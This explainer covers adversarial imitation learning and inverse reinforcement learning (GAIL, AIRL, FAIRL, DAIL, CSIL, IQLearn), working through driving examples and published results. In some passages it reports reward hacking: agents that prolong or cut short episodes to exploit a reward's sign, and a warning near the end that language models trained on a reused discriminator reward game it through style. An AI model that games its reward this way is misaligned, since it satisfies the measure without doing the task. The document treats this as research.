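GAIL's reward changes most among actions the agent takes too rarely and is nearly flat among those it takes far too often. The heuristic does the opposite, so here it gives almost the same reward for keeping speed as for accelerating. Ghasemipour and colleagues give $\log D$ as GAIL's own reward, so descriptions of GAIL's incentives can contradict each other.

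Chirra and colleagues derive the GAIL and AIRL rewards from a general formula. Many divergences have the form $\sum\rho_h f(t)$, where $t=\rho_\pi/\rho_h$ is how many times more often the agent does something than people do, and $f$ is a convex function that is zero at $t=1$. The reward that reduces such a divergence is $-f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Because the slope of a convex function never falls as $t$ rises, this reward never falls as $\ell$ rises. The converse also holds, in that any reward that rises smoothly with $\ell$ reduces some divergence of this form. For the GAIL heuristic, it is twice the KL divergence from an even mixture of agent and human behaviour to human behaviour. (The converse and this example follow from the formula and aren't in the paper.)

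FAIRL's reward is an exception because it rises with $\ell$ only up to $\ell=-1$, where the agent does something about 2.7 times as often as people do, and then falls.

### Does FAIRL minimise forward KL?

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that, with the best discriminator, FAIRL's average reward equals minus the forward KL. In the example, averaging the rewards 0.27, −4.96 and −8.05 over the agent's actions gives −0.314, which is minus the forward KL.

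However, a correct average doesn't guarantee that training moves the policy in the right direction. FAIRL's reward depends on the policy, but the reinforcement-learning algorithm treats it as fixed during each update. To reduce forward KL, the reward for each action must be the derivative of minus the forward KL with respect to the policy's probability for that action:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi(a)}\left[-\sum_b p(b)\log\frac{p(b)}{\pi(b)}\right]=\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}=e^{\ell(a)}$$

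An appendix to Chirra and colleagues' paper lists this function for forward KL too. The two rewards push the example agent in opposite directions:

| Reward | Push on braking | Push on keeping speed | Push on accelerating | Policy after adding the pushes once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{\ell}$ | −0.30 | +0.22 | +0.08 | 84.6%, 12.6%, 2.7% |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$ (FAIRL) | +0.53 | −0.37 | −0.15 | 95.5%, 3.5%, 1.1% |

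The $e^{\ell}$ reward gives the same pushes as behavioural cloning, which also minimises forward KL. FAIRL's reward makes an agent that already brakes too often brake even more. (This comparison is a direct calculation, which neither paper makes.)

Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected $e^{\ell}$ because its average over the agent's behaviour is always 1, which they took to mean that it provides no training signal. But the average stays at 1 only if the discriminator adapts to every change in the policy. The discriminator is fixed during a policy update, when accelerating earns 5 and braking earns 0.67, so the agent can raise its average reward by accelerating more often.

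The calculation assumes a perfect discriminator and a single decision, and FAIRL did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests. With four demonstrations of a running "cheetah" robot, it scored 7,924, compared with 8,043 for AIRL and −62 for cloning. The researchers concluded that adversarial methods beat cloning because these methods match the states the expert visits, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. If FAIRL wasn't minimising forward KL, it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Their DAgger results are better evidence, because DAgger, like cloning, raises the log-probability of the expert's actions, but does so in states the agent reaches. Given the same expert, DAgger scored 8,418 on this robot, close to both adversarial methods.

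Later comparisons were less favourable to FAIRL. It did much worse than the other rewards in a large 2021 study described below, and poorly in both groups of tasks that Chirra and colleagues used. Both research teams suspect the cause is FAIRL's exponential term, which can produce huge penalties. Its reward also pushes in the wrong direction, which may contribute.

### Rewards that prolong or shorten episodes

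Like the likelihood reward, discriminator rewards can bias an agent towards long or short episodes, depending on their sign. GAIL's reward is always positive, so it can favour long episodes. An agent that finished a task in 10 steps, exactly as people do, would earn a total of 6.9. If it circled aimlessly for another 90 steps before finishing, and the discriminator gave each of those steps only a 10% chance of being human, it would earn a further 9.5.

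The heuristic's reward is always negative, so even perfect imitation earns −0.69 per step. An action that ends the episode immediately earns −4.6 if the discriminator gives it a 1% chance of being human. The agent therefore gets a higher total reward by taking that action whenever at least seven steps remain.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but its average over the agent's own behaviour is minus the reverse KL divergence, so the average is never above zero. An imperfect imitator therefore tends to collect negative rewards and may gain by ending the episode early. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is why AIRL and the GAIL heuristic did poorly in simple video games.

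Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, called an *absorbing state*. Both the recordings and the agent's episodes continue in this state until a common time limit, so the discriminator can compare how much time people and the agent spend there. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and people finish after 40, so they spend 20% of the time in the absorbing state. An agent that finishes after 10 steps spends 80% of the time there, so AIRL's reward, the log density ratio, is −1.39 for each step in that state. An agent that finishes after 49 steps spends only 2% of the time there, so the reward is +2.30, which encourages it to finish sooner.

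### Comparing the choices with human and synthetic data

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) made the most extensive comparison of these methods in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, including the reward function, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the discriminator. They used ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations from which they kept every twentieth step. Five tasks involved simulated walking or running robots, and five involved a robot hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations for all but one door task and one hammer task, for which a person controlled the hand.

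In five of the ten tasks, the episode ended if the robot fell over or dropped the pen, so longer episodes were associated with better performance. GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than its rivals on these tasks, but adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier success came from rewarding survival rather than from imitating the expert. This result also casts doubt on older claims for GAIL that were based on tests in which falling ended the episode.

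With an absorbing state, AIRL's reward was best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, and $\log D$ was only slightly worse. GAIL's reward was best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. On the door-opening task, training with human demonstrations worked better when the discriminator was given only the states, not the actions. Orsini and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones in such tests, and that methods developed only on synthetic demonstrations may do badly with human ones.

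This warning matters because most experiments in this field use trained agents as experts. But the human results come from two tasks with one robot hand, which is too little evidence to recommend GAIL's reward for human data in general. Orsini and colleagues also measured success at the task, averaged over training so that faster learning scored higher. They found that removing the randomness from a finished policy improved its score, but the same change could make an agent worse at reproducing how people vary.

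Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often had a larger effect than changing the reward function, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Starting from a cloned policy made little difference, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning. The cloned policy quickly got worse at first because its rewards came from an untrained discriminator.

### A reward function found by search

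Chirra and colleagues looked for a better reward function automatically. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new reward functions as short programs by combining pairs of existing ones, starting with the four in the table above. For each candidate, they trained an agent on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which is the average distance that points in one set must move to form the other. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best function was

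$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big],\qquad \sigma(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. In the yellow-light example, it is 0.12 for braking, 0.74 for keeping speed and 0.80 for accelerating. When the policy matches the human behaviour, it is 0.25 for every action. Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL.

On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best existing method on that game. Results on tasks not used in the search are more informative. DAIL beat all four existing rewards on two other simplified video games, Asterix and Breakout. On five simulated robots, its mean score was significantly higher than theirs, though its median was slightly below AIRL's.

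The advantage over GAIL also depended on how the researchers restrained the discriminator. Averaged over the three games, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert, the scores were:

| Restraint on the discriminator | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay (keeps its parameters small) | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus (discourages confident outputs) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits how sharply its output can change) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
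| Gradient penalty (penalises sharp changes in its output) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's success to how little it rewards poor behaviour. They found that nearly random play typically had a logit around −2. At that logit, GAIL still gives a reward of 0.13, 18% of what it gives when the policy matches the expert, while DAIL gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward for a match. DAIL also produced policies with lower entropy than GAIL's, similar to that of an agent trained on the true reward, which the researchers consider a sign of a clear training signal. Low entropy may have been accurate here because the experts were also agents trained on the true reward, but it would be a fault when imitating people if their behaviour were more varied.

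They also say that their function corresponds to no valid divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. That is true if the average reward must equal minus the divergence, as with FAIRL. But the function rises steadily with $\ell$, so by the earlier argument it does reduce a divergence, the one with $f'(t)=-1/[(1+t)(1+t^2)]$. With a perfect discriminator and small policy updates, it therefore has the same kind of justification as GAIL's reward. (This is again a direct calculation and isn't in the paper.)

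### Instability and irrelevant cues

In practice, the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other and may never settle. If the example agent fully optimises its policy before the discriminator changes, it accelerates at every light. After retraining, the logit for accelerating is −2.30, while the logits for braking and keeping speed become very large because every example of them now comes from a person. The agent therefore stops accelerating altogether, and it may switch again after the next round of training.

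Small policy updates help prevent such swings. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. The discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. Orsini and colleagues found that the best rate could be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's.

A discriminator can also distinguish the agent from humans too easily, using details irrelevant to driving. Suppose the recordings give human speeds in whole kilometres per hour, while the simulator gives the agent's speeds to several decimal places. The discriminator can then identify almost every pair from the decimals alone. It assigns very low logits to all the agent's actions, whether the car brakes or accelerates, so the reward contains little information about how to drive. The logits are low because the density ratio is close to zero for data that include the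 decimals, not because of an estimation error. Engineers have to remove such differences from the data or hide them from the discriminator.

Differences of this kind might explain why the discriminator in the door-opening task did better without the person's actions, since human hand movements may differ from a robot policy's in ways unrelated to opening a door. But Orsini and colleagues' results don't establish this explanation.

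A discriminator trained on few recordings can also memorise them. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is one reason why adding expert data to the agent's practice data brought little benefit. On the humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's significantly hurt performance. Regularising the discriminator makes memorising harder. Spectral normalisation worked best overall in their tests, but standard techniques from supervised learning, such as weight decay, often did equally well. The discriminator needed no regularisation on the easier tasks. Earlier papers had often used only those tasks, so they could not show how much regularisation matters on harder ones.

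### Forgetting, and the use of old mistakes

A discriminator trained only on the agent's latest behaviour can forget what it learned from earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent stops reversing at yellow lights. Reversing soon disappears from the discriminator's training data, and further training may then change the discriminator's logit for reversing with no examples to correct it. If that logit rises far enough, the agent may start reversing again.

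*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Here, training uses only the teacher's text and not its probabilities, which are also missing from recordings of people. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's response to a prompt higher than the student's response to the same prompt. Its score for each new student response is the student's reward.

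Because the discriminator compares pairs, the derivation differs slightly from GAIL's. Let $\tau(y|x)$ be the teacher's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(y|x)$ be the probability of that response among the student examples used to train the discriminator. For two responses A and B, the discriminator sees the teacher give A and the student give B with frequency $\tau_A q_B$, and the reverse with frequency $\tau_B q_A$. The best difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies. The best score is therefore

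$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y|x)}{q(y|x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. This constant has no effect on the student, because the training algorithm compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

The formula depends on $q$, the mixture of examples shown to the discriminator, which can differ from the student's current distribution. Ma and colleagues therefore take half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons. The student still learns only from its newest responses.

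They illustrate the effect with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. With student examples from only the current version, the best scores for A and B differ by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If earlier versions of the student gave A and B equally often, an even mixture of old and new examples contains 35% A and 65% B, and the difference shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to a temporary change in the student.

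The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student matches the teacher exactly, but the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. The mixture then has 65% A and 35% B, so A scores 0.77 more than B, and training pushes the student to produce A more often than the teacher does. (The 0.77 follows from the formula and isn't in the paper.) The bias fades as newer responses fill the pool, which holds responses from only about the last 16 training steps. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward estimate more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition and don't derive it from the training process.

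For their experiments, they used 192,014 responses from GPT-5 Chat to train two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both methods in the comparison started from the same supervised training and used the same number of discriminator examples. Three other language models scored the students' answers on four sets of prompts against reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. The averages over the four sets were:

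| Student | Judge | Current examples only | With the pool | Gain in points, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

The pool gave a higher score in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues point out that these comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they aren't 24 independent tests. The gains are small, and the researchers trained each method only three times per student.

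In one training run, they also checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a new one from the student. When it used only current examples, its accuracy fell below 50% at six points in training, compared with one point when it used the pool. A discriminator with accuracy below 50% rewards the student for being less like the teacher.

With either method, the discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90% over that run. It would be 50% if the student's responses matched the teacher's, so the student was still easy to tell apart from the teacher for most of training. The judges' scores measure the quality of one answer per prompt, not the range of answers the student would give, so they can't show how closely the student eventually matched the teacher. The teacher was another language model, so the gains may not carry over to imitating people, whose responses to a prompt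 may vary much more.

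## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Once an agent matches human behaviour, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it is useless as a reward for training another agent (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates what the person wants, to obtain a reward that stays useful after training.

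Recordings of people can therefore yield a copy of their behaviour, a score for how human an action looks, or an estimate of their goal. At the yellow light, the copy brakes 60% of the time, keeps its speed 30% and accelerates 10%. The score might be an action's log-probability or a discriminator's logit. The estimate would quantify how much drivers want to arrive sooner and how much they dislike crossing on red.

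These products lead to different predictions when the surroundings change. If a city lengthens its yellow lights by two seconds, many drivers who used to stop can now cross in time. The copy still brakes at 60% of lights and the score is still higher for braking, but a program given the drivers' goal could work out that more of them will now cross. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adjust their decisions when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old decisions cannot predict the effect of the new policy.

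### People as noisy optimisers

The obvious assumption is that people always take the best action for their goal, but it leaves the goal almost entirely open. A reward of zero for everything makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were modelling the routes that drivers choose, using data they describe as noisy and imperfect. Their approach allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

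$$p(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of an action, its immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how random people's choices are. With $\lambda=1$, the frequencies at the yellow light imply that $Q$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher for braking than for keeping speed, and $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ higher than for accelerating.

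The exponential form comes from a rule for choosing among policies. Engineers pick some *features* of behaviour, such as travel time or the number of red lights crossed, and many policies match people's averages on those features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the rule as choosing the policy with the highest *causal entropy*, because it adds the fewest assumptions to what the data show. "Causal" means that each action can depend only on what has happened so far, so a driver's choice cannot depend on whether the car in front will brake a second later.

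To find the reward, engineers give it adjustable parameters $\theta$ and raise the log-probability of the recorded behaviour. This is the same score that cloning uses, but the parameters now belong to the reward, and the policy follows from it. Fu and colleagues derive the gradient for undiscounted episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\partial\theta}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

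If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for each weight is the average of that feature in the recordings minus its average under a model that noisily optimises the current reward. In the yellow-light example, the two features could be crossing the line and accelerating. People cross 40% of the time and accelerate 10% of the time. With both weights at zero, the model picks each of the three actions a third of the time, so it crosses 67% of the time and accelerates 33% of the time. The gradients are −0.27 and −0.23, so both weights fall. They settle at −0.69 for crossing and −1.10 for accelerating, where the model, like the people, stops 60% of the time, crosses without accelerating 30% of the time and accelerates across 10% of the time.

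The choice of features matters a great deal. If crossing the line is the only feature, the best-fitting model brakes 60% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 20% of the time. Its feature average matches people's exactly, but it accelerates twice as often as they do.

The second average in the gradient also takes a lot of computation, because every change to the reward changes what a noisy optimiser would do. Early methods solved a full reinforcement-learning problem before each update. Adversarial methods avoid this by using the agent, as it trains, to approximate the optimiser.

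### What a likelihood reward has to do with the goal

Under this assumption, the likelihood reward turns out to be closely related to the person's true reward. Let $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ be the value of being in state $s$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p(a|s)$ gives $\lambda\log p(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$,

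$$\lambda\log p(a|s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

So the temperature times the human log-probability equals the true reward plus two terms that depend on the values of states. Over an episode these terms cancel. The value of each state enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and with a minus sign when it acts there, and the discounts match. Only the value of the starting state is left:

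$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\lambda\log p(a_t|s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

The value after the end of an episode counts as zero. No policy can change $V(s_0)$, so the likelihood reward and the true reward rank all policies in the same order. Researchers call an addition that cancels in this way *reward shaping*.

If engineers maximise $\lambda\log p$ and add entropy with the same weight $\lambda$, the entropy identity applies and the best policy is the human one. Without the entropy term, the best policy is the one that best serves the person's goal. The collapse onto a few actions can then be interpreted as the agent doing what people would do if they stopped making mistakes.

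Whether removing the variation in human behaviour is an improvement depends on why people vary. A chess player who overlooks a winning capture one time in ten is making an error, and an agent that always captures plays better. But suppose six drivers in ten are cautious and four are in a hurry, and each always drives the way they prefer. IRL fits a single goal to all ten and treats the hurried drivers as cautious drivers who often make mistakes. If the agent then always brakes, its behaviour no longer reflects that some drivers were in a hurry.

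The assumption can also give absurd answers. In the earlier crash example, ending the episode costs 13.8 nats once, while driving on by always taking the most common action costs 0.51 nats per step. With 28 or more steps to go, crashing has the higher total log-probability. By the formula above, it must then also have the higher total under *every* reward that explains these drivers. The model's only account of why they don't crash on purpose is that they value the entropy of driving. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

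The model wrongly assumes that how often an outcome occurs always reflects how much people prefer it. If drivers valued avoiding a crash at 100 nats, the formula would predict about one crash in $10^{43}$ opportunities. Real crashes are far more common because drivers don't choose them.

### Turning a cloned policy into a reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, built a method on this relation, which they call CSIL. It has three steps:

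1. Clone the demonstrations to get a policy $q(a|s)$.
2. Define the reward as $\alpha\big(\log q(a|s)-\log u(a|s)\big)$, where $u$ picks actions uniformly at random and $\alpha$ is the assumed temperature.
3. Improve the cloned policy by reinforcement learning on this reward at a lower temperature $\beta$.

"Coherent" means that the cloned policy is already optimal for the reward at temperature $\alpha$. CSIL's reward therefore doesn't damage the cloned policy at first, unlike the reward from an untrained discriminator. The lower temperature in the third step leaves room for improvement.

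Subtracting $\log u$ makes the reward zero in unfamiliar states, provided the cloned policy becomes uniform wherever it has no data. Typical human actions in familiar states earn more than zero, so the agent gains by returning to situations that the demonstrations cover. Outside their data, however, ordinary neural networks often put most of their probability on an extreme action, which would then earn a large reward without any evidence that humans would choose it. Watson and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that its predictions spread out again away from the data. This works only approximately, so they also correct the reward using the agent's own experience.

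In the simplest experiments, agents moved around small grids of states, with the "windy" versions adding a random disturbance that was absent during training. The scores were:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | CSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.257 |
| Several goals, windy | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| One goal, one forbidden state | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
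| One goal, one forbidden state, windy | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

In the task with one goal, the cloned agent was perfect until the wind pushed it off the expert's path.

On tasks with a simulated robot hand, CSIL matched or beat cloning, while adversarial methods struggled. Watson and colleagues also used human demonstrations of a robot arm lifting, placing and inserting objects. Learning these tasks well took up to 200 demonstrations. CSIL's rewards were mostly positive, which favours long episodes, so for these tasks the researchers subtracted the reward's upper limit to make it negative. CSIL also depends on the quality of the cloned policy in a way they don't fully understand. It sometimes solved a task from one demonstration when cloning could not, but it failed when cloning failed despite plenty of demonstrations.

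CSIL suits engineers who want a skill. For imitating how people vary, its third step pulls in the wrong direction. In practice Watson and colleagues penalise divergence from the cloned policy during this step, so for a single choice the best policy is proportional to $q^{1+\alpha/\beta}$, the same formula as for a likelihood reward combined with a KL penalty. With $\beta$ at half of $\alpha$, an agent at the yellow light brakes 88.5% of the time and accelerates 0.4%. (The figures follow from the formula and aren't in the paper.)

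Watson and colleagues say they aren't trying to recover the person's true reward. Their reward still contains the shaping terms, which depend on the environment where the demonstrations took place.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The shaping terms are hard to remove because nothing in the recordings identifies them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that if a policy gives every action some probability, engineers can pick *any* value $v(s)$ for each state and find exactly one reward to go with it:

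$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log p(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Many different rewards make the observed policy optimal, because a reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, even with unlimited recordings and a known temperature.

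Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives $\lambda\log p(a|s)$, so the likelihood reward is one of the possible explanations of human behaviour. It is the explanation in which people care only about their current action, not its consequences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

Under this explanation, drivers at the yellow light like the act of braking. Another explanation is that they care only about where they end up. Being stopped at the line is worth 0.69 more to them than crossing late, and 1.79 more than crossing late at high speed. Both explanations produce the 60/30/10 split, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the city lengthens the yellow.

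Nothing changes under the first explanation, but under the second, the drivers who cross will now do so in time. Suppose we infer from other recordings that crossing in time is worth 2 more than stopping if the driver crosses at normal speed, and 0.9 more at high speed. The model then predicts that drivers will brake 9% of the time, keep their speed 68% and accelerate 23%.

We can tell which explanation is right by recording drivers in different surroundings, but not by recording more of them at the same lights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two sets of behaviour usually identify the reward up to a constant if the people in both have the same reward but the consequences of their actions, or the weight they give to the future, differ enough. For example, lights with short and long yellows might work if the drivers at both want the same things. *Identifiability and generalizability from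 multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explores the same idea.

The two settings must differ enough for the behaviour to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this condition fails. If reshaping the reward with one set of state values in the first setting gives the same result as reshaping it with another set in the second, then the original and reshaped rewards both explain the behaviour in both settings. Even when the condition holds, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch warn that small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the reward if the two settings are nearly alike.

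Noise in human choices helps to infer the reward, because how often people take worse actions shows how much worse those actions are. As the temperature approaches zero, people almost always take the best action, so the recordings show which action is best but not by how much. If the temperature is unknown, however, the recordings can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature produces the same behaviour.

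### What AIRL recovers

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, tries to find the goal from a single setting. It builds the agent's own probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The network learns only $f$. When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $e^{f}$ must equal the expert's probabilities and $f(s,a)=\log p(a|s)$. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, $f$ is still usable at the end of training, but in this simple form it is a likelihood reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward "entangled" with the environment and found that it often just encouraged copying the expert.

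Their solution is to split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate shaping term:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The network can put the shaping in $h$, and engineers keep $g$ as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, the expert is a noisy optimiser of the kind described above, and chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some earlier state can lead to either. The last condition fails in a world that strictly alternates between two groups of states. There, adding a bonus to one group and subtracting a matching amount from the other doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so no method could detect it.

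Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found this last condition unclear about the role of actions. If people have only one action available and chance can take them from any state to any other, all the states are linked, but watching people reveals nothing about what they want. The corrected result also covers worlds with chance, if people have at least as many distinct actions in each state as there are possible next states. Linked states are then both necessary and sufficient. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also show that many observed policies can't be explained by any reward that depends only on the state. This may well be true of real drivers, unless the state includes everything they care about in an action, such as how harsh the braking feels.

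Fu and colleagues used trained agents as the experts in their experiments. In randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When they changed the effects of the actions, an agent trained on this reward was still optimal, while one trained on the unrestricted reward did little better than acting at random.

In a maze, the training route went around the left side of a wall, but that side was blocked in the test. Only the agents with AIRL's state-only reward consistently went around the other side. Their reward depended on the goal's position, whereas the rewards the other agents had learned favoured the old route.

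The hardest test involved a four-legged robot that had learned to run. The researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs, then retrained it on the reward AIRL had learned. The robot learned instead to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, and a GAIL policy trained on the intact robot scored −59. The learned reward was therefore useful, but it clearly differed from the true one.

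Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment is the same in training and testing. On the running cheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert.

A likelihood score can still be useful in new circumstances if each action has the same consequences as before. The shaping terms still cancel, for example, when the agent starts somewhere else or reaches states that people seldom visit but the reference model predicts well. They stop cancelling when the consequences change, because $\log p(a|s)$ still reflects the old ones. In the maze, the score would keep rewarding the agent for turning left towards a blocked passage.

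### When people are biased

All these results assume that people's mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. Many human errors aren't like that. If drivers believe a yellow light lasts four seconds when it lasts three, some who are three and a half seconds from the junction will keep going, expecting to make it, and cross on red.

Suppose some drivers overestimate how long they have before a light turns red, and 40% of them cross on red while the rest stop. If we infer their reward by assuming their beliefs are accurate, crossing on red comes out only 0.41 worse than stopping ($\log(0.6/0.4)$), and we mistake a false belief for a preference. The inferred reward then predicts that 40% would still cross if a countdown display were installed, although most of these drivers would stop. More recordings don't help, since they contain more of the same mistake.

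A close fit doesn't show that the assumption is right either. A theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch shows that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward, however irrational the people it describes. Observing people in a second setting provides a partial check, because there may be no single reward that explains their behaviour in both. That would show that the assumption is wrong, but not whether the cause is a false belief, a changed goal or something else.

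Bias also reverses the benefit of removing noise. If people usually answer a question correctly, an agent that always gives the most common answer is more accurate than they are. But if 60% of people give the same wrong answer to a trick question, the agent gives that answer every time.

### Fine-tuning language models with IRL

Text is a convenient case for IRL because the consequences of an action are known exactly: the chosen token joins the end of the text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to rewrite an existing IRL method, IQLearn, as ordinary fine-tuning with one extra term. For each token in the human text, training lowers

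$$-\log\pi(a|s)+\eta\,\big[\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big]^2$$

The first part is the cloning loss. The expression in square brackets is a reward that explains the policy, and the second part, with weight $\eta$, keeps this reward small. The values $v$ come from the model's logits. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't affect the cloning loss. IQLearn uses this constant to set $v(s)$, the one number per state that behaviour doesn't determine.

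The extra term links each partial text to the next, so training on one token also depends on later ones. Minimising forward KL over whole texts would not have this effect, because that objective reduces to the cloning loss.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned a small version of PaLM 2 on mathematics, summaries of online posts, and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation. These models were small even in 2024. IQLearn gave modest gains in task performance over cloning and larger gains in diversity, which the researchers measured by how much a model's outputs overlapped. The performance gains were greatest with small datasets and long answers. On the smallest sets of news summaries, cloning began to overfit but IQLearn did not.

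Adding an entropy bonus to cloning was a poor substitute, because it increased variety but greatly reduced accuracy. At a weight of 0.1, it ruined the large models' summaries. GAIL worked with T5 only when it started from a cloned model, and it was very hard to keep stable with PaLM 2. IQLearn also needed little compute, because it used only the human text. For the smallest T5 model, an IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for cloning and 451 for GAIL.

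Letting the model also learn from its own text improved diversity further but barely changed its accuracy. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, but Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model that can only add tokens cannot undo a mistake, so it gains little from learning how to recover.

The diversity results are limited evidence about imitation because they don't include a comparison with how much people's answers to the same prompt differ. Less overlap between outputs means more variety, but a model could become more varied than people, or vary in different ways.

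They also examined the rewards themselves, using the version that learned partly from its own text. For each task, they measured the rank correlation between an output's total reward and a standard quality score. It was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, where the quality score depends only on the final number. For cloned models, the correlations were near zero. This comparison is somewhat unfair to cloning because it never trains $v$, so its totals include arbitrary numbers as well as the log-probability of the text.

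Rewards learned from human text can also fail when another model trains on them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) learn a discriminator-based reward and reuse it to avoid the repeated training of an adversarial method. They warn that the simplest way to do this leads to reward hacking, because the demonstrations come from human experts or stronger models, and a discriminator can tell them from the text of the model being trained by style alone.

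## Agents that pursue a goal while staying close to human behaviour

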